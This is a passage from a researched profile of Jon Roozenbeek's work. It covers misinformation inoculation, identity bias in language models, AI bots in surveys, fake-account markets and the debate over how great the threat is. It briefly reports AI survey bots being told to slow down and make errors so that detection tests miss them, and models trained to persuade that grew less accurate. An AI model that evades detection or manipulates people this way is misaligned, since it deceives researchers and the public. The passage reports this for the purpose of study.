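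The two sides may disagree less about discernment than it seems. In the critics' own results, the average score rose after playing in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by 0.01 to 0.03. Several of the groups had fewer than 100 people, too few to detect such a small change, but pooling many experiments would reveal it. So the games probably improve discernment slightly. The two analyses of the games conflict on distrust, and larger samples alone don't explain why. The case for the videos is stronger because their first trials already compared manipulative posts with neutral ones.

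### How quickly it wears off

The effect of inoculation wears off over time. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe two experiments by Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues from 2021. In one, *Bad News* players still rated fake headlines as less reliable after 13 weeks, but they had taken repeated tests in that time. In the other, players took one test straight after the game and the next nine weeks later, by which time the effect had gone.

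Even a single test may help people remember. In *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate post-test* (2024), Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, including Roozenbeek, found that the benefit of a game or video fades quickly if people aren't tested right afterwards. Researchers nearly always give such a test, but people who see an advertisement on YouTube usually don't get one. Studies with an immediate test may therefore overstate how long the effects of a public campaign would last.

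Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran five preregistered experiments over time and found that boosters, or reminders aimed at memory, made the protection last longer (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*). A campaign that used boosters would have to reach the same people more than once, which costs more.

### Does better recognition change what people do?

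Most of the evidence on inoculation comes from asking people questions, but its value depends largely on whether people who can identify a manipulation technique then behave differently online. In *The Psychology of Misinformation* (2024), Roozenbeek and van der Linden review why people believe and spread falsehoods, and discuss inoculation alongside other remedies such as debunking.

There is some evidence that inoculation changes how people respond to misinformation on social media. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) found that inoculated people said they were less willing to share it. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring real behaviour in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*. They had 2,430 people in the UK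 use a simulated social media platform with real misinformation posts, and inoculation reduced engagement with the posts more than warning labels did. But Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Pennycook, reported limited effects in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. They point out that most experiments tell participants to look for a manipulation technique, while people scrolling through a feed get no such prompt.

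In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the question with two preregistered studies on Twitter, now X. They targeted nearly a million users with advertisements showing either the emotional language video or a control video, then tracked what those users posted and shared. They expected the inoculated group to share less from unreliable sources and engage less with negative emotional content, but found no meaningful change.

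However, the result is weak evidence of the video's effect, because Twitter didn't deliver the advertisements precisely to the people on the researchers' lists, and only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw one. If the video had cut bad sharing by 10% among those who watched it, the average across the whole group would have fallen by about 0.75%, which is very hard to detect in something as erratic as posting. Roozenbeek and his colleagues also showed that different time windows and methods of analysis could produce significant effects in opposite directions, so a less careful team could have chosen which effect to publish.

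In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), van der Linden, Roozenbeek and colleagues showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to some 375,000 Instagram users in the UK. Viewers were 21 percentage points better than a control group at identifying manipulation in a headline, and the advantage was still there five months later. That is far more than the 5% on YouTube, and hard to reconcile with the rapid decay found in 2024. But only 806 people answered the quiz, and people who answer a quiz on Instagram may be unusually attentive. Viewers were also more likely to click on a link to learn more, which is real behaviour but very different from deciding not to share a falsehood.

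It is fairly clear that a short video can teach people to recognise a trick, but researchers don't yet know whether people share less misinformation as a result. To find out, a platform would have to randomise which users see the video, record who watched it, and let independent researchers see what both groups share over the following weeks.

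## Work since 2024: AI systems, fake accounts and the size of the threat

Most of the inoculation trials measured what people believed or said they would share. Since 2024 Roozenbeek has published more on the systems that produce and spread content, mainly language models and the trade in fake accounts. An advantage of studying these systems is that he doesn't have to decide which claims are false. In the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), his colleague Anton Dek points out that people across the political spectrum disagree about misinformation. But much inauthentic activity passes through the same market, whatever its purpose, so researchers can "follow the money".

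Dek, who has led data science teams in private companies, was already studying that market in 2022. Yara Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek's other main collaborator in these years, studied mathematics and psychology at New York University. According to the Influence and Technology Lab, she also interned at Nokia Bell Labs, where she worked on Constitutional AI, a way of training a model to follow written principles.

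Kyrychenko led a study of social media engagement before and after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Malia Marks led another on political crises. According to the University of Cambridge, people usually seem to prefer sharing hostile content about an outgroup, but just after a major political event they strongly prefer positive content about their own group. Roozenbeek and Kyrychenko looked for both tendencies in language models.

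### "We are" and "They are"

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A "base" model has learned only to do this, from enormous amounts of text. Developers usually then train it further, or "fine-tune" it, to follow instructions and give answers people like.

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 models of both kinds in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, which appeared in the January 2025 issue of *Nature Computational Science* with Roozenbeek as last author. The researchers gave base models the words "We are" or "They are" and collected at least 1,000 different completions of each. A separate program labelled every sentence positive, neutral or negative. The researchers called it ingroup solidarity if "We are" sentences were more often positive, and outgroup hostility if "They are" sentences were more often negative.

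They used these bare prompts on 56 models. All but four showed ingroup solidarity and all but six showed outgroup hostility. Overall, sentences beginning "We are" were 93% more likely to be positive, and sentences beginning "They are" were 115% more likely to be negative.

These percentages refer to odds, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. Suppose 30% of the "They are" sentences are positive. The odds are then 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 93% gives 0.83, so about 45% of the "We are" sentences are positive.

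The researchers ran the same analysis on human-written web text and on two large collections of real chatbot conversations. They also fine-tuned three older model families (GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ) on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats.

| Source of the sentences | Higher odds that "We are" is positive | Higher odds that "They are" is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models, bare prompt | 93% | 115% |
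| Human-written web text | 68% | 70% |
| Chatbots in real conversations | 80% | 57% |
| Users in the same conversations | 86% | 158% |
| Three model families before fine-tuning | 86% | 83% |
| The same families after partisan tweets | 361% | 550% |

Training on the tweets made the models far more biased, especially against outgroups. But when the researchers first deleted all the positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences from the tweets, a small GPT-2 model ended up no more biased than before training. This is the study's strongest evidence that the bias comes from the training text, because the researchers changed the text and the bias changed too.

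Models that developers had tuned on human preferences were less biased in both respects, and model size made almost no difference. But part of the apparent improvement may come from the prompt rather than the tuning. Many tuned models can't handle a bare "We are", so Hu and colleagues put a random sentence from the web before it. The few models that could answer both kinds of prompt gave mixed results.

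Whether the test measures hostility to an outgroup is also debatable. "They" can refer to a rival group, but in one of the paper's examples it refers to a firm that charges for research. Companies and clubs use "we" to advertise themselves, and one GPT-2 sentence begins "We are a group of talented young people". The models clearly reproduce a difference in tone between "we" and "they", but this may not be the psychological bias that makes people favour their own side. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the test gives a simplified view.

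### Do newer models have the same bias?

The models in the study are now old. The latest of them date from around early 2024, and GPT-2 is from 2019.

In *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1, Grok-3, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. They report that all five favoured "we" and that all except DeepSeek were hostile to "they". But their method differed in that GPT-4.1 scored the sentences, including its own, from 0 to 100. The scores also fit the conclusion about "they" poorly, because DeepSeek got 61 for outgroup hostility and GPT-4.1 only 45. The finding about "we" is therefore more convincing. When the researchers told the models to answer as an American conservative or liberal, both biases generally increased.

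In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in Chinese and found the bias in all of them. For two of the tuned models, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan, the odds were only about 40% higher in each direction. The version published in July 2026 adds that tuning often narrows the gap in sentiment but has less effect on the gap in toxic language, so a model can sound more balanced on average and still produce more abuse about "them" than about "us".

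Removing the bias from inside a model is difficult too. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) identified the internal connections that contributed most to the bias in four models, the newest of which was Llama 3. Disrupting these connections reduced the bias more than disrupting random ones did, but it also substantially damaged the models' general language ability. Choosing the training text more carefully, as Hu and colleagues did, looks more promising.

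A bias in tone matters more if it also affects what a model accepts as true. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents fictional identities and had them answer questions. Agents that had answered correctly then heard two different wrong answers, one from an agent with a similar identity and one from an agent with a dissimilar one. They switched to the similar agent's answer much more often than to the other agent's. The preference almost vanished when the researchers hid the identities, which is good evidence that the identities caused it. These agents ran on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, which are also well behind the current models, so today's best systems may behave differently.

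### His views on generative AI

Roozenbeek's field depends on online surveys, which AI tools can now fill in. Researchers have tended to catch these tools with questions that are easy for people and hard for machines, but such questions are becoming rarer. In *Survey-taking AI tools surpass human abilities*, a comment in *Nature*, Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026) propose tests that exploit the limits of human reasoning instead. For example, a respondent who solves a long puzzle in two seconds is probably not a person. But someone could tell the AI to slow down and make mistakes, so the best tests would use human errors that are hard to imitate.

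It is unclear how common the problem is. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found very little sign of AI agents on nearly all survey platforms. The exception was Amazon Mechanical Turk, where chatbots seemed to have produced 16% of the data. The suspicious answers tended to be inconsistent and to show poor comprehension. This suggests that clumsy bots are rare on most platforms, but a tool that really does surpass human abilities might not have been noticed.

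Roozenbeek also thinks social scientists pay too much attention to AI. In *AI is turning research into a scientific monoculture*, Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden complain that AI increasingly dominates conferences, journals and funding calls, and that many academics have rebranded themselves as "AI researchers". Roozenbeek could be criticised for the same thing, since two of the ten key publications the University of Cambridge lists for him are about AI.

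Some independent evidence suggests that research is narrowing. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that the sociologist James Evans and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied. This supports the worry of Traberg and her co-authors only indirectly, because they object to AI's popularity as a research subject, while Evans and his colleagues measured its use as a tool.

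Roozenbeek sees AI as a potential tool against misinformation as well as a threat. *The Seven Roles of Artificial Intelligence* (Nygren, Spearing and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, examines the strengths and weaknesses of AI in seven roles in fighting misinformation: informer, guardian, persuader, integrator, collaborator, teacher and playmaker. It recommends human oversight, transparency and teaching people to question AI answers. Nygren, who had earlier tested *Bad News* in schools, sees real value in AI for teaching. But in *Generative AI in the fight against disinformation* (Bäckström, 2026), he warned that excessive use could make people "lazy and ignorant" and so easier to fool.

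Roozenbeek has warned that generative AI can help spread propaganda by letting bots adapt their messages to seem more human and to appeal to particular accounts. "Bot armies are getting more persuasive and harder to spot," he told the University of Cambridge.

Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, describe a method they call "cyborg propaganda", which doesn't need bots. A campaign sends an instruction to its supporters' phones, for example to oppose a tax bill. An AI system writes a different post for each supporter, imitating that person's style, and the supporter publishes it with a couple of taps. The software then tracks the reactions and adjusts the next instruction. Rules against bots don't apply, because each account belongs to a real person. Software that looks for copied text also misses the posts, because no two are alike.

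Roozenbeek is one of 15 authors, listed alphabetically after the first, so his share of the argument is unknown. They admit that such apps could also help ordinary citizens organise against richer interests. They propose regulating the companies that coordinate the posts rather than the people who publish them. The companies would be treated like political action committees, American bodies that must disclose their political spending. They also want platforms to open their data to researchers.

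Their evidence that the technology exists is fairly good. It includes leaked documents and a commercial product with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The reporting on that product apparently comes from a co-author, Rory White. They offer much less evidence that the technology changes votes or opinions.

### The price of a fake account

In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science*, Roozenbeek and his colleagues studied manipulation without reading any messages, by examining businesses that sell a way round phone verification (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025). Most platforms text each new user a code to check that a real person with a phone is registering. These businesses run "farms" of thousands of SIM cards, receive the code on one of their own numbers and pass it to the customer.

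Anyone who wants a thousand fake accounts therefore needs about a thousand codes. The price of a code is a large part of the basic cost of manipulation, whether the buyer wants to run a crypto scam or influence an election. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) publishes this price daily for more than 500 platforms in every country, along with the number of verifications for sale. The team identified 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses four at a time and keeps the others in reserve.

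The University of Cambridge gave these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country, across platforms | Price | Platform, worldwide | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

The team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification to buy one. Other researchers had uncovered a network of 1,140 AI-run accounts on X. Verifying that many accounts would cost $114 at the average British price and about $5,620 at the Japanese price. Even the higher sum is trivial for a government, but it might deter a small scammer who has to replace lost accounts every week.

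The researchers also examined prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a verification rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. They found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. Roozenbeek attributes the difference to the visible phone numbers tied to Telegram and WhatsApp accounts, since a foreign number would give an impostor away and the buyer therefore needs a local one. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most users noticing.

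This makes sense, and the contrast between the platforms fits his explanation. But the rises are small in money terms, around 11 cents on Telegram and 15 on WhatsApp. Vendors may also charge more because they expect demand to grow, and some of the extra buyers may be scammers or marketing firms taking advantage of an election. The price rises are therefore consistent with influence operations but aren't enough to identify one.

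A price has other limits as an indicator. It doesn't show who bought an account, what they did with it or whether anyone believed them. It also doesn't measure the account's value to the buyer, because competition between vendors pushes prices down towards the cost of supply. Quality varies between providers too. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and more than 90% with another. If the first charged for failures, each working account would cost almost five times the listed price. Dek adds that governments often use their own infrastructure, in which case their activity wouldn't appear in the index.

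COTSI should be most useful for judging new laws. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. If enforcement works, British verifications should become scarcer and more expensive. Since prices also rise with demand, researchers will have to look at how many verifications are for sale and at similar countries without a ban.

### How large is the threat?

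Fake accounts may be cheap and AI may write convincing posts, but how much harm they do is disputed. Roozenbeek took a clear side in June 2024 in a *Nature* comment, *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, written with the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and others. They pointed out that false beliefs remain widespread even about the Holocaust and the 2020 US election, where the facts are beyond reasonable doubt, and defended efforts to counter such beliefs.

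The same issue of *Nature* carried *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* by Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues. They reviewed studies of what people see online and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that a small fringe who already want it account for most of the exposure. In their view, commentators also exaggerate the role of algorithms and blame social media too readily for problems such as polarisation.

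Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had applied similar reasoning to AI in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They thought fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more tailored to individuals were overblown. There are already more falsehoods online than people want, so producing more should make little difference. Propagandists could also make convincing fakes long before generative AI.

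The evidence since then has not clearly favoured either side. In March 2026, during the war that followed Israeli and US strikes on Iran, hundreds of AI-generated videos spread on X. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes one that showed missiles falling on Tel Aviv. It fooled a former French ambassador to Israel, who shared it, so AI fakes can deceive people who know the subject well. But the video had only tens of thousands of viewers, a small audience for X, and nobody has shown that it changed what they thought about the war.

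Experiments on persuasion are more worrying. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also made the models less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect, which partly supports Simon and his co-authors. However, the participants were paid and had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, whereas a propagandist must first get people's attention.

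In *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2025), Ecker, Roozenbeek and their co-authors replied to the sceptics that misinformation is fairly common if defined broadly enough, and that it does affect beliefs and behaviour. In 2024, Jennifer Allen, David Rand and Duncan Watts, who also co-wrote the sceptical review in *Nature*, estimated that Facebook posts which cast doubt on COVID-19 vaccines but which fact-checkers had not flagged reduced Americans' intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged falsehoods did. Many of the unflagged posts were accurate but misleading, such as a news report about a doctor who died two weeks after his injection. The problem therefore looks much larger if such posts count as misinformation than if only flagged posts do.

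The two sides disagree less about the few people who consume the most false and extreme content. Even a small share of a large population can be enough people for a riot. Budak and her colleagues think the risk of real harm is greatest among these heavy consumers, and they want platforms held to account for that content.

They mainly disagree about whether misinformation changes the behaviour of people who were not already looking for it. Roozenbeek co-wrote a consensus statement that takes a cautious position, *Using psychological science to understand and fight health misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2026). It lists the extent of misinformation's effect on real-world behaviour among the significant questions that remain. In *Misinformation as strategy*, Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) propose that misinformation also wears down shared standards of truth,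 even when it persuades nobody of a particular claim. This harm could be serious, but it is harder to test, and loud warnings about misinformation might contribute to it.

Researchers can't ethically show falsehoods to millions of people to measure the effects, but a platform could hide posts by known fake accounts, and accurate but misleading posts, from randomly chosen users for several months. Outside researchers could then compare those users' vaccination rates, voter turnout and trust in elections with those of other users. If the differences were negligible across several countries, including some outside the West, where evidence is scarce, Roozenbeek and those who agree with him would have to concede part of their argument. The British ban on SIM farms offers a cruder test that doesn't require a platform's cooperation, provided the ban makes fake accounts expensive enough to reduce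 the number in use.
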